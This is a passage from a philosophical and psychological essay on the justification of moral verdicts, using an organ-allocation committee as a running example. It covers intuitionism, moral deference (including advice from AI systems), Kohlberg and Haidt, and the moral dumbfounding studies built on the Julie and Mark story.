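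Self-evident truths need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which may seem false until one thinks of a woman who carries her daughter's embryo. Some claims are also obvious without being self-evident. Bedke borrows Sarah McGrath's example that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone who had never heard what smoking does could fully understand that claim without having justification for believing it. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, regards it as an advance that, on Audi's account, understanding a self-evident claim justifies belief without compelling it.

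The main objection to intuitionism is that people disagree. If understanding a moral principle were enough to justify believing it, moral philosophers should have converged on the same principles by now. But Ross held that a promise counts in its own right, while Henry Sidgwick, who also relied on self-evident principles, used them to argue for utilitarianism. Intuitionists reply that many disputes are about something other than the principles themselves. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Two others may agree that saving five people is a reason to push the man off the footbridge and that his death is a reason not to, but weigh these reasons differently.

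These replies work better for disagreements about cases than about principles. A utilitarian who denies that promises count in themselves need not be mistaken about any non-moral fact, and she isn't merely giving promises too little weight. She presumably knows what a promise is. On Audi's definition, she could understand the principle and fail to see that it is true, but she can say the same of Ross, and neither of them can use the definition to find out who is right.

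Many recent intuitionists rely less on self-evidence and more on how things seem. A stick half in water seems bent, and that gives a person some justification for thinking it bent until she learns about refraction. Michael Huemer and others treat moral intuitions the same way. Someone who believes a verdict because it seems true to her has some justification for it, which further evidence can defeat. This version does cover the silent member's verdict about A.

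Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that self-interest, emotion and the wording of a question are known to distort moral intuitions. In one experiment that Bedke describes, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked people about trolley cases. On average, people slightly disagreed with an action when the description mentioned the death it would cause and slightly agreed when it mentioned the lives it would save. Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on an intuition that other people do not share to trusting one thermometer from a box of a hundred when some are known to be unreliable. He thinks that anyone aware of these problems needs independent support for an intuition, and that their belief then rests on inference after all.

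Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that she may only need to rule out the distortion. A driver who has had her eyes tested still believes there is a cyclist ahead because she sees one, not because of the test. If that is right, the silent member does not owe her colleagues an argument for A, but she should have some assurance that her confidence does not come from A's charm or the order of the files.

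### Letting principles and verdicts correct each other

John Rawls described a more systematic way of checking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and called its goal *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgements, the verdicts she reaches calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from them, and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a verdict conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible on reflection, and she continues until her principles and verdicts fit together. She can start without proving any of her verdicts, though she may later have to give up any of them.

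The committee might begin with its verdict for A and propose that a kidney should always go to the patient who will gain the most years. But the members notice that this would favour a stable patient of twenty over a patient of fifty who will die within the month. They cannot accept that, so they add urgency to the principle. Later they feel inclined to pass over a man who neglected his diabetes, but the principle they find to support this would also exclude a climber who lost her kidneys after a fall on a dangerous route. Nobody wants to exclude her, so they conclude that their verdict against the man reflected only disapproval, and they drop it.

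Critics object that the method may only make prejudices consistent. Suppose every member of the committee starts out convinced that respectable people deserve organs more than others do. The committee could adopt a principle about "contribution to the community", adjust a few details and make the principle fit its verdicts perfectly. Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs coherent does not make them credible if they had no credibility to begin with. Sidgwick had already warned that familiarity can make current opinion look self-evident.

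Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that some intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, such as whether someone kills by pushing a person or by throwing a switch. Bedke replies that no experiment can show that this difference is morally irrelevant. That is a moral claim, and Singer and Greene rely on intuition to support it. They are using some intuitions to discredit others, which is how reflective equilibrium works.

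Norman Daniels and other defenders propose a wider version, in which people also test their views against rival moral theories and what is known about psychology and society. The prejudiced committee would then have to consider evidence that its idea of respectability depends heavily on income and class, though its members might still explain it away. So reaching equilibrium does not prove that a verdict is true, and a group whose members have similar backgrounds should be especially cautious about its agreement. But anyone who calls the committee's starting point a prejudice needs moral judgements of her own, and it is not clear what better method she could use to test them.

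### One thought too many

Looking for a justification can itself be a fault. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams discussed Charles Fried's case of a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might want to justify saving her, perhaps by a general rule that permits people to favour their families. Williams thought that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he saved her simply because she was his wife, without the further thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

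The husband has a motivating reason that he could easily state, but he lacks a further principle to support it. The case is therefore mostly about his character, and so about the second question. It doesn't show that no such principle exists or that nobody should ever look for one.

Defenders of impartial theories have used this distinction in reply. Peter Railton, a consequentialist, separates what makes an act right from what the agent should think about, so he can approve of a husband who acts without calculating. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, suggests that a man can act directly from love while his sense of duty stays in the background. His sense of duty would stop him if, for example, he could save his wife only by throwing someone else out of a lifeboat. Susan Wolf thinks such replies miss part of Williams's point. On her view, the extra thought may be one too many even when the man reflects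 calmly outside an emergency, because a loving person might not think his love needs moral permission.

Williams's case offers little support for deciding on behalf of others without giving reasons. The rescuer needs no justification for saving his wife because he is close to her. If a committee member's husband were Patient B, the same closeness would make her unfit to judge between the patients, and she would have a reason to leave the room.

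### Taking someone's word for it

The member who relies on a trusted colleague does have a reason for her verdict, which is that he said so. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral claim that comes without supporting reasons *pure moral testimony*. Her example is a person who wonders whether she may eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer. But many philosophers think something is amiss if she believes that eating them is wrong only because her friend says so.

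Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) gave the problem its usual name. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* notes that it is a puzzle for moral realists in particular, who think there are moral facts to find out. In other fields with facts to find out, some people know more than others, and the rest defer to them without embarrassment. If morality resembles those fields, it is odd that moral deference looks suspicious.

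One response is that moral knowledge does not exist, so nobody can pass it on. Hills replies that people who believed this ought to stop making moral judgements. But people who are uneasy about moral testimony usually think they should work out moral questions for themselves.

Another response is that reliable moral advisers are hard to identify. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, doubts that this is the whole explanation. He imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about routes. Many people who happily follow the map would feel that something was wrong with relying on the moral app, and Howell thinks the feeling remains even if we assume objective moral truths and experts who know them. He also describes a man with amnesia who, on learning that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie,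 should probably believe it again. If the man learns that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems problematic to adopt that belief just because he once held it, even though he has no special reason to think that his former self was incompetent or trying to manipulate him.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that people are suspicious of moral deference because deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is suspicious on any subject. This may explain much ordinary unease, since most people doubt that their friends are moral experts. It explains less well why people are uneasy about deferring to an app that everyone accepts is more reliable than its users.

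Howell thinks some deference is more troubling than other deference. A person may defer about the facts behind a moral question, such as how animals experience pain, and this seems harmless. If her parents ask whether they were good parents, she may ask a priest who shares her values how to weigh honesty against honouring them. Here the priest works out what her own values imply. Deference is most troubling when she adopts a new fundamental value only because someone else holds it.

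### What moral understanding requires

Hills thinks that deference fails to provide moral understanding. On the account she first gave in 2009, a person who understands why a verdict is right must judge correctly that it is right and what makes it so. She must also be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the verdict is right
2. explain why it is right in her own words
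3. reach the verdict from the reasons for it
4. reach the right verdict in a similar case from the reasons that apply there
5. give the right reasons when she is told the verdict
6. give the right reasons when she is told the verdict in a similar case.

The last few abilities separate understanding from knowing the reason. A colleague might tell a member that A should have the kidney because A's need is more urgent. The member would then know the verdict and why it is right, but she might not know what to do if the patient with the more urgent need would survive the operation by only a few weeks. Hills compares understanding to practical skills such as swimming, which people usually have to learn by practice rather than by being told.

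Her argument against relying on pure moral testimony runs roughly as follows:

1. An act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who acts on pure moral testimony acts because of what she was told, and does not respond directly to those reasons.
3. So her act may be right, but it lacks moral worth.
4. A virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly, and for this she needs moral understanding.
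5. Pure moral testimony does not normally provide that understanding.
6. So relying on it is usually less than morally ideal.

Hills's conclusion is modest, since she accepts that children may rely on testimony, and so may adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who was sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognizing it except in blatant cases. Jones thinks that when women he knew called certain men sexist, Peter should have believed them even though he could not see why. Hills compares such people to someone who lacks self-control around alcohol. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but it doesn't follow that someone without self-control should try to.

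Julia Markovits rejects the second step. If a doctor recommends a medicine, her patient has good reason to take it, even if he knows nothing about pharmacology. Markovits thinks that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence she has, and a reliable adviser's word is evidence. Someone who acts on it may therefore be acting for the reasons that make her act right. Hills answers that the doctor still has expertise that her patient lacks. Similarly, a moral adviser sees what makes the act right and the person who defers does not, and Hills doubts that Markovits can account for that difference.

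The list of abilities is also open to question. Mill's governor might judge new cases very well, but he could not explain his verdicts, so on Hills's account he lacks moral understanding. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. A member who spent years on dialysis may grasp what the wait does to a patient better than a colleague who can describe it more fluently.

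The dispute is partly about which abilities count as understanding. Someone who wants to know how the governor will decide the next case should care most whether he can reach the right verdict from the facts. Someone who has to train his successor, or tell the losing party why they lost, needs the governor to be able to explain his verdicts. A person can reach the right verdicts without being able to explain them, and it doesn't help to insist that only one of these abilities is understanding.

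A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a simpler objection to Hills's argument. If understanding is valuable, a person should not settle for being told the answer, but it does not follow that she should refuse to believe it. Believing a reliable adviser does not reduce the understanding she already has, and may stop her from abandoning a correct view over a misguided doubt. The committee member can vote for A today on her colleague's word and ask him to explain tomorrow. This seems right, though Hills still has a good argument against people who never ask for an explanation. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* adds that testimony can itself provide understanding when it is cooperative and the hearer does more than defer.

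Howell instead traces the trouble to character. As Hills summarizes his view, virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. A man who learns from someone else that he should give to the needy may act on it and do nothing wrong. But if he had to be told, he may have lacked the appropriate feelings, and he may still feel nothing when he gives. Hills replies that intuitions can be just as isolated from feelings and motives, since a person can see that something is right without caring much about it. She adds that believing a reliable adviser could be the first step towards the kind of character Howell admires.

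### In defence of deference

*Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (2024) calls people "pessimists" if they think that trusting moral testimony differs normatively from trusting other testimony, and "optimists" if they deny it. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* argues for optimism, starting from ordinary advice. Someone who is too angry with her brother to judge a quarrel fairly may sensibly ask a friend what she owes him. Sliwa thinks that relying on such advice is good and does not differ in kind from relying on moral testimony, so there can be no general objection to relying on moral testimony.

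She also explains why the philosophers' examples look bad. Some involve adults who need to be told that it is wrong to kill innocent people. Their ignorance is alarming, but given that ignorance, it is better that they ask. Pessimists can reply that good advice often points out something the other person then sees for herself. By Howell's definition that is not deference, because the adviser's word prompted the belief but no longer sustains it. This reply does not cover every case, though. The angry sister may be unable to see what her friend sees until she calms down, and she may have to act before then.

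David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer to another person's moral judgement. Other things being equal, everyone ought to minimize the risk of doing wrong. If an adviser is more likely to be right, a person who insists on her own judgement takes a greater risk of wronging someone.

Suppose that a committee member picks the right patient in 80 of every 100 cases and her colleague in 95, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 23 of every 100 cases, and he will be right in 19 of those and she in 4. If she follows her own judgement whenever they disagree, she will back the wrong patient in 15 more cases than if she had followed his. This may develop her moral understanding, but the additional mistakes will harm patients.

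Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about deference, and he explains it by the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. A person can care about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be (*de dicto* concern), or about the particular things that make acts right, such as A's suffering (*de re* concern). Moral emotions are normally *de re*. Someone who knows only that an expert has called an act wrong has nothing more specific to feel guilty or indignant about. Enoch thinks this also explains why people are uneasy about opaque moral evidence in general, which indicates that a verdict is right without revealing what makes it right.

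Hills and Howell both accept that deferring can be right, and Enoch accepts that it can leave something out, so they disagree largely about how much it matters that a person does not see the reasons for herself. It seems to matter a good deal over a lifetime, since someone who always deferred would be helpless without her adviser, but it matters much less when a person has one vote to cast and A's life may depend on it.

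Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, defends a much more radical possibility, that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. He expects few readers to find this plausible at first, but argues that it deserves to be taken seriously. It would reverse intuitionism, because the chain of reasons would end with someone's testimony rather than an intuition. An obvious difficulty is explaining what could have justified the first person to testify.

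### Moral advice from AI

Howell's app was a thought experiment in 2012, but people can now ask AI systems moral questions. *Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) argues that the usual objections to the existence of moral experts fail, then considers AI assistants as a source of ethical advice. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that artificial moral agents need not undermine *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

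The older arguments apply fairly directly to AI assistants. An assistant that works out what a user's own values imply is in the position of Howell's priest, while one that gives her new fundamental values raises the more serious worry. Enoch's argument applies only if the assistant is more reliable than its user on the question at hand, which may be hard for her to establish.

Unlike Google Morals, a chatbot can give reasons for its verdicts. A user who reads only the verdict is still deferring. But if she also reads the reasons, finds them sound and comes to believe the verdict because of them, she is no longer deferring in Howell's sense and may be able to judge the next case without asking.

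## People who cannot justify what they judge wrong

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist whose methods dominated research on moral judgement for decades, scored people's reasons rather than their choices. He would have found it hard to assess a committee member who is sure that A should have the kidney but cannot say why. His interest was close to the third of the five questions, how well people understand their own verdicts. Later psychologists doubted that the stated reasons had much to do with the verdicts. If they are right, a person's reasons are also a poor guide to the fifth question, how she will judge the next case.

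### Kohlberg's stages

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has a dying wife. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay later. The interviewer asked whether Heinz should break into the shop and steal the drug, then kept asking why, sometimes changing the case, for example by asking whether Heinz should still steal it if he does not love his wife.

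Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages, each of which can support either choice. He thought people pass through the stages in order as they grow up, though many adults never reach the last two.

| Stage | What matters | Why Heinz should steal | Why he should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | Avoiding punishment | People will blame him if she dies | He will go to prison |
| 2. Self-interest | What one gets in return | He needs her at home | Prison would cost him more than losing her |
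| 3. Relationships | What family and friends expect | A good husband would do it | He would bring shame on his family |
| 4. Social order | Duty and the law | He took on a duty to her when he married | Society cannot work if people in need break the law |
| 5. Social contract | Rights and rules that people could agree on | Her right to live outweighs the druggist's property | The law protects everyone's rights, and he should try to change it openly |
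| 6. Universal principles | What anyone could accept from any position | Anyone who might turn out to be the wife would put her life first | Others may need the drug as badly, and their lives count equally |

Someone who tells Heinz to steal the drug could be at any of Kohlberg's six stages, and two people who disagree about what he should do could be at the same stage. Kohlberg eventually dropped the sixth stage from his scoring manual because he found too few people in his interviews who reasoned that way.

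Kohlberg's interview scores measure moral judgement only if people judge by the reasons they give in the interview. Kohlberg thought they did. If he was wrong, a high score may show only that someone argues well.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that Kohlberg had the usual order of events backwards. On his social intuitionist model, a verdict normally comes to mind by intuition, and reasoning starts afterwards, when someone asks for a justification. The person then behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. The model has six links:

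1. Intuitive judgement: a person hears about an event, and a verdict comes to mind with a feeling of approval or disapproval, without any steps that she is aware of.
2. Post hoc reasoning: she looks for arguments to support the verdict she already has.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she gives those arguments to other people, and sometimes they change their minds.
4. Social persuasion: the mere fact that her friends have reached a verdict draws her towards it, even if they give no arguments.
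5. Reasoned judgement: she reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition, although the intuition may persist beneath the surface.
6. Private reflection: while thinking about the case, perhaps by imagining herself in someone else's place, she has a second intuition that competes with the first.

The first four links form the core of the model, and Haidt expected the last two to operate less often. He used "intuitionist" for a claim about psychology, not for a philosophical theory of how moral beliefs are justified.

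Haidt's model gives other people's reasons a considerable role in moral judgement. In one of his examples, a woman tells a friend that a man called Robert has mistreated her. The friend will probably take her side without asking for Robert's reasons. But if the friend is also friends with Robert, she may defend him, and the two women may trade arguments until one of them sees his behaviour differently. Haidt thought that such arguments work by triggering new intuitions in the listener, not by their logic. The women will probably move closer to agreement if one of them starts without a strong intuition, but arguing may push them further apart if both start with strong and opposite ones.

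Haidt was describing how people judge, not how they should. He accepted that following intuitions often leads to bad decisions in public policy and medicine. He presented his model as a plausible alternative, since much of the evidence for its links came from research on subjects other than morality. He thought Kohlberg's interviews created the reasoning they recorded, because a stranger who challenges every answer forces people to deliberate in a way they rarely do in everyday life.

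### Julie and Mark

Haidt's most famous evidence concerns moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a moral judgement but cannot give a reason for it. He had seen signs of it in an earlier study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993), which asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Some people justified their disapproval only by repeating it, saying, for instance, that it is wrong to eat your dog.

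Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tried to produce the effect by interviewing students at the University of Virginia. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, put the number of students at 31, while McHugh (2018), in the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, gives a final sample of 30.

The students faced five tasks. One was the Heinz dilemma, which gives people plenty to argue about. Two were stories about harmless taboo violations. In the first, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on holiday in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to repeat it, and keep it a secret that brings them closer. In the second, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats flesh from a corpse donated for research. The last two tasks were requests that had little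 to do with morality. The interviewer asked the students to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and to sign a paper selling him their soul for two dollars, though a note on the paper said it was not a real contract.

After each answer, the interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student said that Julie and Mark risked having a disabled child, he pointed to the contraception. If she said they would suffer emotionally, he pointed out that in the story they do not. If she called the act disgusting, he replied that this does not make it wrong.

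At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and by the end 32% did. That is a net change of about four people, or some 15% of those who had disapproved. The students defended their verdicts better on the Heinz dilemma than on the two taboo stories, where they more often admitted that they had no reasons or said that the act was just wrong. This flustered some of them, but not all. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that Scott Murphy, who ran the experiment, called some of the students "comfortably dumbfounded".

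The study is influential, but its evidence is thin. It had about thirty participants from one university and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh points out that it also gives no count of how many students were dumbfounded. At the end, 68% still disapproved, but some of them could have had good reasons for their verdict, so this figure doesn't show how many were dumbfounded. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) reports that in a later study by Haidt and Matthew Hersh, the proportion who were dumbfounded and kept their verdict ranged from 7% to 60% across eight stories.

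### Did people believe the story?

Royzman and colleagues compare the students to a woman who eats only dolphin-free tuna. A coworker offers her a can without the dolphin-free label and says that no dolphins died for it, but she still refuses. Her refusal is unreasonable only if dolphins are her sole concern and she fully believes him. Similarly, the students have no reason to condemn Julie and Mark only if they believe that nobody was harmed and think that only harm could make the act wrong. Björklund and colleagues had not checked whether the students met either condition.

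Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found four parts of the story. The students mostly accepted that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (an average rating of 83). They gave lower ratings to the claims that the pair would never have sex again (37), that their relationship would come to no harm (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20).

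The second study repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. They could choose reasons from a printed list of possible harms and add their own. The interviewer then told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons across the 21 fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, 13 of them after hearing the rebuttal. These students looked dumbfounded by the original study's standards.

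The interviewer next asked whether they could actually believe what the story said. All 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. When he pointed out to 17 of them that they had given up reasons they evidently still held, all 17 agreed that they should not have. Some could not explain why they had done so, but most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm could occur.

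Ten of the students had also said that the act broke a moral rule, which a rebuttal about harm does not answer. Seven of these ten still said later that they had no strong reason. So the interview could make people withdraw even reasons it had not challenged. Haidt had complained that Kohlberg's interviews manufactured reasoning, but his own interviews seem to have suppressed it. However, someone with no *strong* reason may still have a weaker one, so choosing that statement was not a very good sign of dumbfounding.

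The third study tried to count the people who were really dumbfounded. Of its 53 students, 68% disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. Four weeks later, the students answered questions about whether they believed the story and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. Only 14 both accepted that Julie and Mark had done no harm and thought that harmless violations are acceptable. Ten of those 14 had no objection to what Julie and Mark did. The other four disapproved, with neither harm nor the broken norm as a reason.

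The researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the conflict. One woman withdrew her verdict. Another kept it and gave up the principle that only harm matters. One man explained that he had meant to report what society thinks and did not himself disapprove. The other man kept both his verdict and the principle that contradicted it, so by this method one person in 53 (about 2%) was dumbfounded.

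That figure depends partly on which students are counted. The 53 include 17 who never disapproved and so could not have been dumbfounded. Before the interviews, four of the 36 who did disapprove (11%) had neither of the reasons the researchers looked for. Students with at least one of the two reasons were more likely to disapprove: about 82% did, compared with 29% of those with neither.

This pattern does not show whether the disapproval or the belief in harm came first. Haidt had raised the same problem about abortion. People who think that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, but their opposition might have produced the belief. Similarly, students may have found it hard to imagine Julie and Mark's relationship surviving because they already disapproved of the pair. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, and cite work by Kurt Gray and others suggesting that people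 automatically infer harm when they think something is wrong. They reply that the students sincerely believed in the harm, wherever the belief came from, so they did not lack reasons. This is a fair answer to the claim that people hold such verdicts without any supporting reasons, but it does not answer Haidt's wider claim that the reasons come after the verdict, because a belief in harm produced by the verdict would be a post hoc justification.

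### Is "it's just wrong" a reason?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret people who say only that incest is wrong. McHugh counts such statements as failures to give a reason, because they repeat the verdict. Royzman and colleagues think many of them are clumsy appeals to a rule. In their second study, six students began with such a statement, and all six turned it into an argument when the interviewer asked them to say more. One explained that incest is inherently immoral and that this was incest, so it was immoral.

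That argument is valid, but its main premise is the one Haidt's interviewer wanted the student to defend. Someone who says that promises must be kept is in the same position if nobody will accept the rule without a further reason. For an intuitionist such as Ross, a person whose justification ends with a general rule is not obviously doing worse than one whose justification ends with harm. But few students in the third study ended with the rule. When the researchers asked those who thought norm violations inherently wrong to give a further reason, about 71% of the answers appealed to bad consequences for people in general.

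### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) object in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that endorsing a reason is too easy. A person who ticks a box saying that the relationship might suffer has not shown that this is why she disapproves. They propose that she should also be able to mention the reason before anyone suggests it, and to apply it consistently to other cases.

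In their first study, the researchers therefore asked people to explain their verdict in their own words straight after reading the story. They set aside only those who gave a harm-based or norm-based reason unprompted and later endorsed it. In the second study, they used further questions to test whether people who appealed to harm applied the same standard elsewhere. Few of them mentioned, endorsed and consistently applied it. In both studies, some of the remaining participants admitted that they had no reason for their verdict.

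These are better tests of sincerity than ticking a box, but they may exclude too many real reasons. Someone may disapprove of Julie and Mark because of the risk to their relationship, yet not object to boxing, which is also risky. She might think that the boxers' risk is smaller or more worthwhile, or that it matters less because it is physical. Verdicts that seem inconsistent therefore do not prove that she never relied on the reason. Requiring her to mention the reason unprompted works only if people can report what led them to a verdict, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

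McHugh and colleagues also reject the count of one dumbfounded student in 53. Royzman and colleagues had identified four before the interviews, which is significantly more than zero (p = .041), while the one who remained afterwards is not. McHugh and colleagues argue that the interviews reduced the number by putting students under social pressure to be consistent, even though Royzman and colleagues had blamed social pressure for dumbfounding. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* make the simpler point that even one dumbfounded person shows that dumbfounding occurs. The notes add that Björklund and colleagues had predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over a dilemma like Heinz, and that a study of Julie and Mark alone cannot test this prediction.

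The two women who revised their views in those four interviews can also be seen as doing what Rawls recommended when a principle and a verdict conflict. The interviewer may well have pressed them, but people also revise their views when someone points out a contradiction because they want to be consistent.

McHugh and colleagues tested the original prediction more directly. According to the same lecture notes, the first study in their 2017 paper found a clear difference between the dilemmas that invite reasoning (Heinz and a trolley case) and the two taboo stories. The difference was weaker in their later studies, which participants completed on a computer and may have rushed. In 2023, McHugh and other colleagues found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. The cannibalism story produced the most dumbfounding in China, but the trolley case, in which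 somebody obviously dies, produced the most in the other two samples. If that result holds up, dumbfounding is not limited to harmless acts that disgust people, and disgust cannot fully explain it.

Attempts to find the cause of dumbfounding have made little progress. If people are dumbfounded because looking for reasons takes effort, a distracting task should make dumbfounding more common. Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that such a task did this without changing people's verdicts. McHugh tried to make reasons harder or easier to find in seven studies, four of which used a distracting task, and describes the resulting evidence as weak. In a 2023 paper, McHugh and colleagues make a stronger case that distraction reduces reasoning in general, but according to the lecture notes, they found no clear effect either way for the story of Julie and Mark.

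### Harm that might have happened

In both the original study and Royzman's, the interviewer told people that no harm had occurred. Someone could still object to the risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, because he could not know he would make it. Julie and Mark also did not know beforehand that they would have no regrets.

Stanley and colleagues tested whether people judge an act by its risk of harm. They used the cannibalism story and a version of the Julie and Mark story in which the two are first cousins, a change meant to reduce the number of people giving the most severe rating. In their first experiment, 238 people rated how likely the act was to have caused harm and how wrong it was, each on a seven-point scale. People who rated harm as more likely also tended to rate the act as more wrong, with a correlation of .64 for the cousins story and .42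 for the cannibalism story. For four other stories about taboo acts, the correlations were between .54 and .63.

The last experiment varied what its 636 participants were thinking about. Half read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as that the contraception might have failed. The other half read three neutral ways things could have been different, such as that the cousins might have gone to Switzerland. Those who read about possible harms judged both the cousins (5.04 vs. 4.57) and the cannibal (6.46 vs. 6.11) more severely.

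So the risk of harm can affect these verdicts, but the effects are small, and people in the neutral group already disapproved of both acts. They may have thought of the risks themselves, but the experiment cannot show that they did. In five of the six stories for which the researchers measured disgust, disgust was more closely related to the verdict than risk was. Stanley and colleagues accept that feelings may also influence the verdicts. They argue that earlier studies had shown only that disgust and disapproval go together, and that a sense of danger might explain part of that connection. They interviewed nobody, so their results explain how people who seem dumbfounded could have a reason, but don't show how many of them do.

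### Having a reason without being able to give it

Some people may still be unable to give a reason for a verdict, even when nobody is pressing them, but there can be reasons for it all the same. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson calls what Julie and Mark did reckless and licentious, and thinks that people would be less willing to leave their bodies to the laboratory if they learned about the cannibal. These normative reasons count in favour of the verdicts even if no student thought of them. Jacobson also suggests that students who ran out of replies had simply conceded to an interviewer with more authority.

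But a justification that a philosopher supplies later may not have influenced the student. Like the silent committee member, she judged for a reason only if something relevant led her to the verdict, whether or not she can name it. *We Know More Than We Can Tell* describes an experienced physician who senses at once that something is wrong with a patient but cannot say what. The physician is presumably responding to the patient's colour or breathing, and it would be odd to say that she had no reason to worry.

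Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons defend a similar view of moral verdicts in *Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment* (2007). They argue that a principle can be part of how a person's mind works and guide her verdicts without ever coming to mind. This would explain why a dumbfounded person feels she has a reason when she cannot find one. But one could attribute almost any verdict to a hidden principle after the fact, so the proposal is useful only if the principle also predicts what she will say about new cases, for instance that she would be less troubled if Julie and Mark had grown up apart and met as adults.

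Peter Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that a judgement based on feeling can still respond to reasons, because feelings are partly learned. Someone who has spent years in a family has learned a lot about what harms families, and her unease about Julie and Mark may draw on that knowledge even if she can't put it into words. On this view, the students who distrusted the story's happy ending had learned something that the interviewer was asking them to ignore.

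But people also learn prejudices in this way. Someone who grew up among people who despised interracial marriage might feel the same unease about a mixed couple and be equally unable to explain it. She cannot tell from the feeling whether it comes from knowledge of families or from her neighbours' contempt. The physician finds out which of her patients were really ill, but people seldom get such clear corrections to their moral verdicts, and hardly any of the students can have had experience of incest between consenting adult siblings to learn from. Railton shows that a verdict may rest on good reasons even when the person cannot state them, but someone who has only the feeling to go on should be less confident than many of the students were.

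Frank Hindriks raises a different objection in *How Does Reasoning (Fail to) Contribute to Moral Judgment?* (2015), which is that participants in the dumbfounding studies condemn strangers, so the results reveal little about how people reason when deciding what to do themselves. He points to Albert Bandura's research on moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that harmful conduct is acceptable, for example by deciding that the victim deserves it or that someone else is responsible. In these cases reasoning changes the verdict, though often for the worse. A committee member who wanted the donor's relative to have the kidney might at first feel clearly that this would be wrong, and then reason her way to the opposite view.

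## Whether stated reasons produce moral verdicts

Most people who think that A should have the kidney could say why, but they may have come up with their reasons after reaching that verdict. This matters to the third of the five questions, because someone who is wrong about what her verdict is based on may also be wrong about how well founded it is. It matters even more to the fifth, because a stated reason helps to predict her next verdict only if something like it influenced the last one.

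A consideration can influence a verdict without any reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes reasoning as active or explicit thinking, in which a person tries to reach an answer guided by her assessment of her reasons. A candidate's urgent need might lead a committee member to vote for that candidate through such reasoning, or it might do so immediately, much as a doctor can see from a limp which leg hurts. An experiment can therefore show that a consideration affects verdicts without showing whether anyone reasoned from it.

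### Principles that people follow but do not state

One way to find out what affects a verdict is to give people two cases that differ in a single respect. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues did this in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), with about 5,000 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. The visitors came from 120 countries, though most were from English-speaking ones.

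The first pair was the standard trolley cases. Of those who read about a passenger turning a train onto a side track, 89% thought it permissible, compared with 11% of those who read about a man shoving someone off a footbridge. Unlike turning the train, the shove uses the victim as a means, involves physical contact, and creates a new threat rather than redirecting an existing one.

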